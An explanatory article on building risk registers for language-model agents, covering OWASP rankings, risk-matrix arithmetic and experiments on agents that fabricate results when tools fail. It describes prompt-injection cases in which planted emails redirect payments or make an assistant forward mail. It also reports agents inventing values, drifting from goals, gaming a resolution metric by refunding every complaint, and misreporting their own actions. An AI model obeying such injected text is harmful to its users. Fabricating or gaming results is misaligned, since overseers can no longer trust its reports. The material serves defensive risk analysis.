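# Risk registers for language-model agents: hallucination, goal drift, prompt injection and excessive agency

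## What a risk register for an AI agent records

A risk register is a maintained list of the things that could go wrong in a project or system. Each entry has a rating, the name of a person responsible and a plan for dealing with the risk. Construction managers and cybersecurity teams have long used registers, and organisations have begun to write them for AI agents. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops.

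A risk register for an agent needs to cover at least four failures. Fluent hallucination is a confident, well-written statement that the agent's evidence does not support. Goal drift occurs when the agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it started with. Prompt injection is text, often hidden in an email or a web page, that changes the model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. Excessive agency means the agent has more power than its task needs. The register pairs each failure with an early, observable sign and a measure that prevents or limits the harm. People can test whether the sign comes before the harm and whether the measure reduces it.

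### How a wrong sentence becomes a wrong action

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a governance framework that came largely out of Singapore's government technology agency, break an agent down into a language model, instructions, tools and memory. The loop that connects them is simple:

1. Software sends the model one long text, containing the instructions of the company that runs the agent, the user's request and a description of each tool.
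2. The model writes a reply. If the reply is a tool call, it names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example a payee, an account number and an amount.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call. It runs the search, queries the database or sends the money.
4. The software adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next reply. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when it hits a limit on the number of steps.

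An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of the instructions, replies, tool calls and results in one run. Catching a failure early requires checking the trajectory or the tools' logs.

A company's AI purchasing assistant might read email and the web, query a supplier database, send email and pay invoices. An employee asks it to pay the March invoice from a supplier, Northfield Paper. The assistant searches the mailbox, finds nothing, and makes up a plausible invoice number. The employee might notice the false number in a chat reply, but here the assistant puts it directly into a payment call, and nothing checks it unless somebody has added a check.

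Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*: people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse. They add that the agent may repeat or compound the error before a person notices. This can happen because the agent works in a loop. OWASP, a community that publishes lists of software security risks, describes agents in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as systems that feed the output of earlier model calls into later ones. If an agent invents an invoice number at the third step, that number is part of the evidence at the ninth, where it looks much like something the agent found.

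The damage can be lost time rather than money. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's commentary on the newest edition of OWASP's list, describes a hypothetical coding assistant that hallucinates a security flaw and files a critical ticket about it. An on-call engineer then spends three hours investigating.

### Where registers come from and what their columns hold

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) quote that definition in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary standard, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This includes good effects as well as bad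 ones, but a register for an agent deals mostly with the bad ones.

In project management the register is usually a spreadsheet. Saffin and Laryea interviewed ten project managers at seven UK organisations for *The use of risk registers by project managers* (2012). Nine of them started with a team workshop to brainstorm risks. They typically scored each risk by multiplying its probability by its severity, coloured the result green, amber or red, and reviewed the register about once a month. Most of the managers considered the register essential in their opinion, but Saffin and Laryea called for research on how far registers actually help managers control risks. The same doubt applies to registers for agents, since Khoo and his co-authors leave validating the risks and controls in theirs to future work.

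Cybersecurity practice added more structure. Quinn and colleagues' template has twelve fields, including a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the response and its cost, an owner and a current status. A useful register adapted to an agent needs roughly these columns.

The *risk* column describes a scenario. Quinn and colleagues give "I'm worried about floods" as an example of an entry that nobody can analyse. A usable entry describes a hurricane whose storm surge floods a data centre, and the revenue lost while the servers are down. By the same standard, "The assistant invents an invoice number and pays the wrong supplier" is a better entry for the purchasing assistant than "hallucination".

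The *cause* column records how the scenario starts. Khoo and colleagues ask that every entry state the part or capability of the agent where the risk originates, the type of failure, and the resulting hazard. They recognise three types of failure: the agent performs badly by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or one of its tools breaks. Recording the failure separately from the hazard is useful because very different failures can lead to the same loss.

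In ISO's vocabulary, a risk's *owner* has both the accountability and the authority to manage it. Authority matters for agents because a developer may be able to rewrite the assistant's instructions but not change its payment limits, which makes that developer a weak owner for the risk of a wrong payment.

*Likelihood* and *impact* depend more on the setting than on the model. Khoo and colleagues point out that a hallucination that might be tolerable in marketing copy would be unacceptable in a legal document.

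The *early signal* is something in the trajectory or logs that tends to appear before the harm. NIST's template has no column for it, although Quinn and colleagues suggest keeping risk indicators in a separate, longer record for each entry. An agent's mistake can lead to a payment within seconds, so the signal belongs in the register itself, where the risk's owner will see whether one exists.

Khoo and colleagues use *threshold* to mean the level of impact and likelihood at which a risk needs explicit controls. In their worked example of a research agent, 38 risks applied in principle, 10 passed the company's threshold, and those 10 required 17 controls. Once the agent is running, a threshold can also mean the level of a signal at which somebody acts. For example, one unmatched invoice number might be enough to hold a payment, while one unexplained change of plan might only be logged.

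The *mitigation* column records the measure that makes the failure less likely or less harmful, and *residual risk* is what remains afterwards, which is rarely zero. Khoo and colleagues give the example of a filter trained on past prompt injections, which may not recognise a new one.

### Three routes to the same wrong payment

Suppose the company finds at the end of the month that it has paid the wrong party instead of Northfield Paper. The bank statement shows the payee and the amount, but not which of at least three possible failures caused the payment.

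The assistant may have found no invoice and hallucinated a number that happened to belong to another supplier in the database, so the money went to that supplier.

Another possibility is that the assistant's goal drifted. The employee had asked it to renew the usual paper order and pay for it. After forty steps of comparing prices, the assistant was in effect looking for the best deal, and it placed and paid for an order with a cheaper supplier that nobody had chosen.

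Alternatively, someone planted an instruction in an email that appeared to come from Northfield, telling any automated assistant to use a new bank account. The assistant treated this as a command, although the email was untrusted content, meaning material that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouched for.

The three failures may cause identical losses, but their trajectories look quite different. The hallucinated invoice number has no source in the record. No new instruction or observation called for the change of supplier. The new bank account does have a source, but one the agent should not have trusted. A single detector is unlikely to catch all three, which is the main argument for giving each failure its own row.

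OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions happen "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and names hallucination and prompt injection as common triggers. In the purchasing example, the agent has excessive agency because it can pay any account, in any amount, without asking anyone. It has this power on every run, including the many on which nothing goes wrong. This resembles what Quinn and colleagues call a vulnerability, a condition that does no harm until something exploits it, such as a building being made of flammable wood.

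Excessive agency is more a condition of the design than a trigger, so the company can find it before the first run by reading the list of tools and permissions. By correcting it, the company can also reduce the danger from several triggers at once. OWASP describes an assistant that is meant to summarise a user's email but has a plug-in that can also send messages. A malicious email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. If the developer picks a plug-in that can only read email, the assistant can't forward anything through it, however clever the malicious email is. Excessive agency is third in OWASP's latest ranking, announced in September (OWASP, 2026).

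The purchasing assistant is a harder case because its job is to pay invoices. Its developer cannot remove the payment tool and has to decide how much payment power is too much. A list of approved bank accounts would stop the payment to the attacker's new account, but not a payment to another approved supplier under an invented invoice number.

The condition and the trigger can also be hard to distinguish. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to "sort out the overdue invoices" and it pays all of them, including two that are in dispute. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant's permissions were broad enough to let it make the disputed payments without any hallucination or prompt injection.

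### Signals before the harm, and measures before and after it

A complaint from Northfield that its invoice is still unpaid is reliable evidence of failure, but it arrives too late to prevent that failure. In guidance that draws on the chemical sector, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, warned that too many organisations rely on failure data and so discover weaknesses only after something has gone wrong. Quinn and colleagues distinguish between evidence of past failures and early warnings in computer networks. An audit of logins can establish that a breach occurred, whereas a rise in outsiders scanning the network may indicate that an attack is coming while there is still time to respond.

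Early signals and after-the-fact findings are hard to separate, as Hopkins (2009) argued about hazardous plants in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. With an agent, the same observation can be either one. A mismatch between an invoice number and the supplier database is an early signal if software catches it before the payment call goes through, but an after-the-fact finding if an accountant catches it the next morning, when the money has already left. The difference depends on the lead time, which is the number of steps or minutes between the alarm and the harm, and on whether a person or system can act within it.

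Mitigations also differ in when they work. Some prevent the failure or the harmful action, as when the assistant has no tool for adding new payees. Some detect it, such as an alert when a payment does not match an invoice. Others contain the damage, such as a daily spending cap, which limits how many wrong payments can follow the first but does not make the first less likely. And some undo it, for instance by asking the bank to recall the money. OWASP lists activity logs and rate limits as measures that will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the damage. The category of a check can depend on how it is set up. Checking that an invoice number traces back to a source is detection if the result is simply logged, but prevention if the payment waits for the result.

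Undoing an action is the weakest of these for an agent that deals with the outside world, because an email can't be taken back once someone has read it, and a recalled payment comes back only if the money is still in the receiving account.

### A first-draft register for the purchasing assistant

A first draft might look like this. It leaves out owners and ratings, which depend on the company.

| Failure | Early signal | What it looks like here | First mitigation |
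|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent hallucination | Citation mismatch: a cited source does not exist or does not support the claim | The assistant cites an invoice that is in neither the mailbox nor the supplier database | Grounding check: hold the payment until invoice number, payee and amount match a record the assistant actually retrieved |
| Goal drift | Plan drift without rationale: the plan changes and the record shows no new instruction or observation as a reason | The task was to renew an order with Northfield; the assistant starts negotiating with another supplier | Compare the current plan with the original request at fixed points, and ask the user about any unexplained change |
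| Prompt injection | Instructions found in untrusted content | An email tells automated assistants to use a new bank account | Treat the text of emails and web pages as information only, and block any change of payee or account that comes from it |
| Excessive agency | Attempted action beyond user authority, meaning beyond what the user has authorised for this task | The employee approved one invoice; the assistant tries to pay three | Have the payment system, not the model, check every call against the authorisation and refuse the rest |

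The mitigation for hallucination follows Claim-Check-Act, a pattern OWASP recommends in its 2026 list. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security firm Citadelo, explains that the system generates a claim and acts on it in separate steps, and verifies the claim in between. The mitigation for excessive agency follows OWASP's older advice to enforce permissions in the systems that carry out the action, rather than rely on a language model to decide what it may do.

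The check in each row has an obvious weakness. A grounding check confirms only that a value came from somewhere, so the bank account in the attacker's email would pass unless the check also specifies which sources count. Plan drift is visible only if the agent's plans and reasons are recorded, and an agent can supply a plausible reason for nearly any change. Every invoice in a purchasing inbox is a request for payment, so a check that flags all instructions in untrusted content would flag every invoice and be useless. The authority check works only if somebody has written down what the user authorised. If the authorisation covered only the amount, a payment of the right amount to the wrong supplier will still pass.

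The draft also has no row for a broken tool, the third kind of failure that Khoo and colleagues recognise. If the supplier database times out and returns an empty result, the fault is in the database, but the first visible sign may be an invoice number the assistant made up.

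## How risks are chosen and ranked: expert votes, incident counts and published lists

A company that wants to improve on a first draft of its risk register can take rows from a published list, such as OWASP's Top 10 for applications that use language models. OWASP reports that people downloaded the latest edition more than 10,000 times in its first two days. For earlier editions, hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks mattered most. For the August 2026 edition, OWASP also counted incidents, so readers can compare what security specialists worry about with what appears in public records.

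### How OWASP combined a vote with a count of incidents

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, described the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. Only 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

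Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leaders deliberately gave incident data a low weight because they did not want one noisy year to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The weight, a quarter, was still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed sharply.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways |
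| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of private or confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More power than the task needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from third parties |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with what a model learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust resources |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False or unsupported output that looks credible |
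| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users don't normally see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index that supplies documents to the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output to other software without checking it |

Of the four failures in the purchasing assistant's register, only goal drift has no entry here. Misinformation is the nearest entry to fluent hallucination, but it is broader because it also covers incomplete answers and errors caused by ambiguous prompts or biased data.

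Excessive agency rose three places, with support from both the vote and the incidents. Larry Maccherone, who founded the software firm Lumenize, does not accept the result. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency may make the system less secure. His objection is more about the remedy than about how often excessive agency leads to damage.

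Misinformation is the clearest case of incidents changing the order. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident count, a difference Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. It rose only two places, and an example with invented ranks shows why. Suppose a risk comes ninth in the vote and second in the incident count, and OWASP averages the two ranks, giving the vote a weight of 0.75 and the incident count 0.25. The result is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, or roughly seventh place.

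Prompt injection ranks first because of the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts alone, so its incident rank was eleventh at best. By the same arithmetic, its first place looks odd. Even if it came first in the vote, its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk that came second on both measures would score 2 and rank above it. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, which would allow a large lead in the vote to make up for a low incident count.

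### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP says the incident count understates the risk of prompt injection because of a "defense effect". Security teams work so hard to block these attacks that few clean exploits reach a public database.

An incident count roughly measures residual risk, since it covers the failures that got past existing defences. An expert who votes on risks may instead be thinking of what would happen without those defences. A company that dropped its own protection because of a low incident count would be making a serious mistake.

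But the count of prompt injection incidents would also be low if attackers rarely tried it, or if they often succeeded and nobody recorded it. To tell these possibilities apart, one would need to know how many attacks people attempted, how many the defences blocked, and how similar systems with weaker defences fared. If OWASP is right, the weakly defended systems should suffer many more successful attacks. Incident collections can't settle this because they leave out failed attempts.

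Wilson complicated the explanation when he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are improving at detecting them. If so, the count is probably not low because of the models' own resistance. The effective defences would have to be in the surrounding software, such as limits on what a fooled model can access. That is plausible, since an injection that fools the model but achieves nothing is unlikely to be recorded in a public database.

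Reporting bias could produce much of the same pattern. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, so a flaw in a widely sold assistant may get an entry even if nobody ever exploits it, while an attack on one company's private purchasing assistant may get none. The company may never learn that an email caused the wrong payment, and if it does, it has reasons not to disclose it. False output is often easier to spot, because anyone can look up a citation and find that it doesn't exist. Visibility might therefore explain part of misinformation's high count and part of prompt injection's low one. OWASP allows for gaps in the prompt injection records but takes the misinformation records closer to face value. This judgement may be right, but the incident data don't establish it.

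Machine classification introduces errors of its own, which matter most for rare categories. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 of the 6,639 records describe prompt injection and a classifier recognises 70% of them, or 140. If it also wrongly applies the label to 2% of the other 6,439 records, it adds 129, and the count of 269 is too high, with almost half the labels wrong. If it applies no false labels, the count of 140 is too low. A single accuracy figure for the whole classifier would not reveal either error.

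Many incidents also fit several categories. When a planted email gets an assistant to forward private files, a classifier could reasonably choose prompt injection (the cause), sensitive information disclosure (the result) or excessive agency (the condition that made the leak possible). If the classifier tends to pick the result, it will undercount prompt injection. The 1,075 records that lacked enough detail could skew the count further if attacks whose cause nobody established are especially common among them.

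A company with a tool-using agent has another reason for caution, because OWASP's project leaders say that this list covers models as components inside an application and that the risks of a model with tools and memory belong on a separate list. The records cover language-model systems in general, so a chatbot's false answer can count alongside a mistaken payment by an agent.

The counts also don't measure the rate of incidents per agent. If 1,000 agents cause 10 incidents in one year and 10,000 agents cause 40 the next, the number of incidents quadruples but the rate per agent falls from 1% to 0.4%. Something similar may explain the rise of excessive agency. Jeremy London, an engineering director at Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most applications in 2024 were chat interfaces or single-step tools, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. Such a shift would have increased the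 number of incidents involving agents even if each agent were as safe as before.

The vote has weaknesses too. Practitioners who saw prompt injection at the top of earlier lists may rank it first partly for that reason, and the project's sponsors include companies that sell AI security products. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. Neither estimates how likely a particular company's agent is to fail, so the ranking is better evidence that a risk belongs in a register than of how high it should rank there.

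### Lists for agents

OWASP published its separate list for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe public comment and expert review with hundreds of contributors. They don't mention a vote or any weighting of incidents, but they tie six of the ten entries to a named incident, which shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

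The list has no separate entry for hallucination. The closest entries are "cascading failures", in which false signals spread through automated pipelines, and "human-agent trust exploitation", in which a confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action. The list for language-model applications has no entry for goal drift, so a company that copied only one of the two lists would leave one of these risks out of its register.

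Khoo and colleagues' Agentic Risk and Capability framework gives companies a method for generating risks instead of a ranking. Each entry must combine the *element* where the risk originates, the *failure mode* and the *hazard* in a short *risk statement*, which comes with recommended controls. An element can be a component such as the model or a tool, a design feature such as access controls, or a capability such as running code.

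For the purchasing assistant, the element might be the capability to carry out business transactions. The failure mode is manipulation by an outsider, and the hazard is fraud. The resulting statement could read, "The assistant pays an attacker's account because of instructions in an email."

Companies must adopt the "cardinal" controls and should adopt or adapt the "standard" ones. The "best practice" controls are recommended for high-risk systems. For prompt injection through malicious websites, Khoo and colleagues suggest a filter that detects attacks, another that cleans up web content before it enters the prompt, and a structured search service in place of scraping whole pages.

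GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems*, a page on the framework's website, describes a register of 46 risks, each supported by a real example or an academic study. The number means little by itself because it depends on how finely the risks are divided. Khoo and colleagues counted 48 that applied to a single coding agent. GovTech advises companies to keep only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps out far-fetched entries but introduces reporting bias, because the register will lack failures that nobody has published.

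The framework does not require an observable signal for each risk, because it treats monitoring as part of the system's design rather than a field in the entry. Some of the controls would produce a signal anyway, such as a filter that can log every prompt injection it detects. But if the clean-up filter lets a malicious instruction through, nothing raises an alarm. A company using this register would have to add the signals itself. For the website risk, it might look for a tool call that comes soon after the agent has read a web page and that the user's request does not explain.

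The failure modes are too broad to supply these signals. GovTech gives two examples of "agent failure": a coding agent that recommends a nonexistent library function, and a customer-service agent that refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate. A simple lookup would catch the nonexistent function, but somebody would have to compare the agent's behaviour with what the company wanted to catch the refunds.

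Syed and colleagues come closer to recording an early signal. In their September 2026 taxonomy, they rate the severity of twelve example failures on four criteria: how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could detect the failure before the harm. The fourth criterion is almost exactly what an early-signal column needs, but they merge all four into one rating, so a reader can't tell which failures are easy to detect. The ratings also do little to set priorities, since five of the failures are rated critical and the other seven high. Syed and colleagues say that the ratings are illustrative and that nobody has validated them empirically.

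The table shows where the four failures fit in each scheme. The numbers in the agentic column are entry numbers.

| Failure | OWASP, language-model applications | OWASP, agentic applications | Khoo and colleagues | Syed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent hallucination | 7th, as misinformation | No separate entry | Agent failure | Fabricated citations in a medical report: critical |
| Goal drift | No entry | Closest is 10, rogue agents | Agent failure | Mentioned as "value drift", without a rating |
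| Prompt injection | 1st | 1, agent goal hijack | External manipulation | Agent runs an attacker's code: critical |
| Excessive agency | 3rd | 2, tool misuse, and 3, identity and privilege abuse | Spread across capabilities and access controls | Personal data sent to an outside search service: high |

Goal drift has the weakest position of the four risks. This may be because it is rare or because it is hard to recognise as an incident. If an agent gradually strays from its task and buys the wrong paper, the company may record only a bad purchase.

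### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Once a company has listed its risks, it has to decide which to deal with first. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm, given the context and the controls in place. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply them. If the likelihood is a probability and the severity is measured in money, the product is the expected loss. For example, a 10% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $5,000.

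Registers seldom contain such numbers. Khoo and colleagues recommend scoring likelihood and impact on five-point scales. These scores only rank risks, so a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2. The scores can also be arbitrary. In the coding agent example, Khoo and colleagues give the deletion of database tables or files a likelihood of 4 out of 5, while describing such failures as relatively rare and not easy to reproduce. Someone else could read that description and choose a 2. The risk would then fall below the hypothetical company's likelihood threshold of 3 and drop off the list of 25 that need controls.

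Khoo and colleagues set separate thresholds for impact and likelihood instead of multiplying the scores, but this can exclude severe risks. In their example of a research agent, the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. A risk with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 qualifies for controls, while a catastrophic risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 does not, even though its scores have a higher product (15 versus 12).

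Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side, bands of impact along the other, and a rating or colour in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox criticised this method in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and a small example shows the main difficulty. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at one third and two thirds into bands that score 1, 2 and 3.

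| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Bands | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.34 | Medium, medium | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.116 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.65 | Low, medium | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.208 |

The matrix rates A above B, although B's expected loss is about 80% larger. A is barely inside the medium band on both scales. B is just below that band on likelihood and near the top of it on impact, but the rating doesn't depend on where a score falls within a band. Risks in the same cell can therefore have very different expected losses. A risk of 0.66 on both scales gets the same rating as A, but its expected loss is 0.436, nearly four times as much.

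Cox also argued that a matrix can be worse than useless when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. For example, a company might use a simpler grid with a single cut at 0.5 on each scale to rate risks whose likelihood and impact always add up to 0.75. A risk of 0.375 on both scales gets the lowest rating because it is below both cuts, and its expected loss is 0.141. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and an impact of 0.65 gets a higher rating because its impact is above the cut, but its expected loss is only 0.065. Every risk in this example with the lower rating has a larger expected loss than every risk with the higher one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

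An agent's more frequent failures may well tend to be less severe, though real risks won't follow this pattern exactly. The purchasing assistant might often invent a minor detail that costs little to correct, and only very rarely send a large payment to an attacker.

Matrices are useful in workshops because a team hardly ever knows that a likelihood is 0.32 rather than 0.34. A matrix gives people from different departments a quick way to state their guesses and discover where they disagree. The ranking is also more reliable if each band covers a factor of ten and the team adds the band numbers for likelihood and loss, because a risk whose total is at least two higher then always has the larger expected loss. These are good reasons to use a matrix as a first sort, but much weaker reasons to let a cell decide whether a risk gets any controls. For risks near a boundary, the team could at least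 write down a range for the probability and the loss before relying on the colour.

Excessive agency is hard to score by any of these methods because it is a condition that makes other failures more damaging. Ghosh and colleagues calculate the risk of a whole system from the risks of its parts, partly to account for such effects. Suppose the purchasing assistant makes two payments a year on invented invoice numbers, at an average cost of $1,000 each, and has a 5% chance each year of sending $100,000 to an attacker. The expected annual losses are $2,000 and $5,000. Capping each loss at $10,000 would leave the first figure unchanged and reduce the second to $500.

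If the company also entered the $5,000 in a row for excessive agency, it would count the same loss twice. It would do better to record the $4,500 a year that the limit saves and compare that with the cost of having employees approve larger payments.

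## Hallucination: experiments with failing tools and cited sources

Votes and incident counts suggest that hallucination belongs in a register. Experiments can test what triggers it and whether a check would stop it, which votes and counts don't show. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools and compared the agents' subsequent reports with the right answers.

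### What agents do when a tool fails

The test environment gives each agent eight tools for working with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Its 30 tasks require a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if one tool fails.

Software makes a chosen tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, so a retry works about half the time. The other six faults persist. In five of them, the tool denies permission, requires a login, can't find a file, exits with an error or returns garbled output. The sixth is "partial success", in which the tool reports no error but returns incomplete or altered data, such as half the rows of a table.

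Kaynar and colleagues tested four models three times on each suitable combination of task and fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. A separate model classified each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. An answer was correct if it gave the known result, even if the agent had worked around the fault. It was fabricated if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

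| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so we can learn little about how an agent fails from its success rate. All four models are weaker than the best available now, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

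The type of fault mattered slightly more than the model, explaining about 6% of the variance in fabrication compared with about 4%, but neither predicts an individual run well. When a tool returned partial data, agents fabricated in 38% of runs. When it refused permission, they fabricated in 15% and failed honestly in 78%. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's output contained nothing that the software could degrade.

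A further test kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after a refusal. This is good evidence that most of the extra fabrication comes from the content of the result rather than the interruption. The gap was small for the weakest model (37% after partial data and 33% after a refusal).

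### Silent ingestion

Agents that kept retrying a failing call fabricated less often than those that soon stopped. On persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that repeated it at most once. In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first sees the data, and bases its answer on them. In one run, a tool returned half the rows the agent needed. The agent added them up correctly and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the right figure was $48,750.

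The wording of such an answer doesn't reveal the error. The agent could have reported $48,750 in the same sentence and with the same confidence. Because the agent has no information that anything is missing, its fluency and confidence don't differ between healthy and failing runs, so they aren't useful signals of failure.

A count of failed calls would mislead a monitor in a different way, because an alarm after three failures would mostly go off for agents that were about to report that they could not complete the task.

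Telling the agent never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not help with partial data (38% without the instruction and 40% with it). Written reasoning seems to help more. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose to 25.6%, perhaps because an agent that reasons in writing sometimes notes that a result looks incomplete. Software could search the trajectory for such remarks, but it would miss cases where the agent made none.

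Agents can also be wrong about the effects of their own actions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe an agent that had to notify several people about their passwords. Its click to switch from Mike Chen's chat to Mark Johnson's failed. The page still showed Mike's chat, but the agent carried on as if it had switched and sent Mark's password to Mike. The paper classifies hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the instructions, the record of earlier steps or the current state of the environment. In this case the password was genuine, so a grounding check would have had to compare the intended recipient with the open chat.

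### A four-stage check on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a Monitor, a stronger model that follows the run once an error has appeared and can send the agent corrective instructions. The Monitor also puts the final answer through a check with four stages:

1. *Trace the values.* Software extracts the main values in the answer and searches the tool outputs for them. It objects if none of them appears.
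2. *Ask for a checkable restatement.* If the answer contains no value that software can check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. *Recompute totals.* If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, software calculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under stage 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. *Test for a changed question.* A language model judges whether the answer addresses a materially different question from the one in the task. Its instructions tell it not to judge the arithmetic or look for fabrication.

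An objection at any stage sends the answer back to the agent, which may revise it once. A mistaken objection therefore adds some delay but doesn't necessarily ruin a correct answer.

An early version of the Monitor used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. The model didn't have the right answer, so it could only judge how plausible the answer looked, and a fabricated total can look as plausible as a correct one. The later version leaves the model a narrower question that it can answer by comparing two texts.

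With the full Monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth stage, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The full Monitor's supervision during the run contributed to these results, so they don't measure the effect of the answer check alone. The supervision also requires many extra model calls, 6.4 per run on average. It reduced fabrication by 6.9 percentage points for one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, but also lowered that agent's correct recovery by 5.7 points.

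The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs because no error had appeared to activate it. Recomputing the total doesn't help either, because the retrieved rows do add up to $32,000. The software would have to detect that rows were missing. A database tool could report how many rows matched the query as well as how many it returned, and the register could list any difference as an early signal. Kaynar and colleagues did not test such a signal.

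Tracing can also miss an error when the number is real but describes something else. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A test for whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

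The purchasing assistant could make the same mistake by paying February's amount on Northfield's March invoice. A check that only searched for the amount would find it in February's records and approve the payment, so the grounding check in the draft register compares all the payment details with a single record.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses the words around a number to identify its source. It certified only about a quarter of the claims, but people confirmed 78 of the 85 it certified. Most of the claims it could not certify were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). So a failed check is a reason for someone to look at the number, but only weak evidence that the number is false.

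### Four ways a citation can be wrong

When an agent writes a report, citations do much of the work of tracing values to tool results. Suppose the purchasing assistant writes that Northfield raised its prices by 6% in January, and cites a web page. The citation can fail in at least four ways:

- The page does not exist and never did.
- The page exists but doesn't support the claim. It might describe Northfield without mentioning prices.
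- The page supports only part of the claim, for example because the 6% rise applied only to coated paper.
- The page supports the claim, but the assistant didn't rely on it. The model produced the figure from its training and then found a page that agreed.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the source also influenced what the model wrote.

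Researchers usually measure citation correctness with two numbers. *Citation precision* is the share of citations whose source supports the attached statement. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that have one or more citations fully supporting them.

| Statement | Cited source | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield was founded in 1987 | Company website | Yes |
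| It supplies 40 schools | Local newspaper | Yes |
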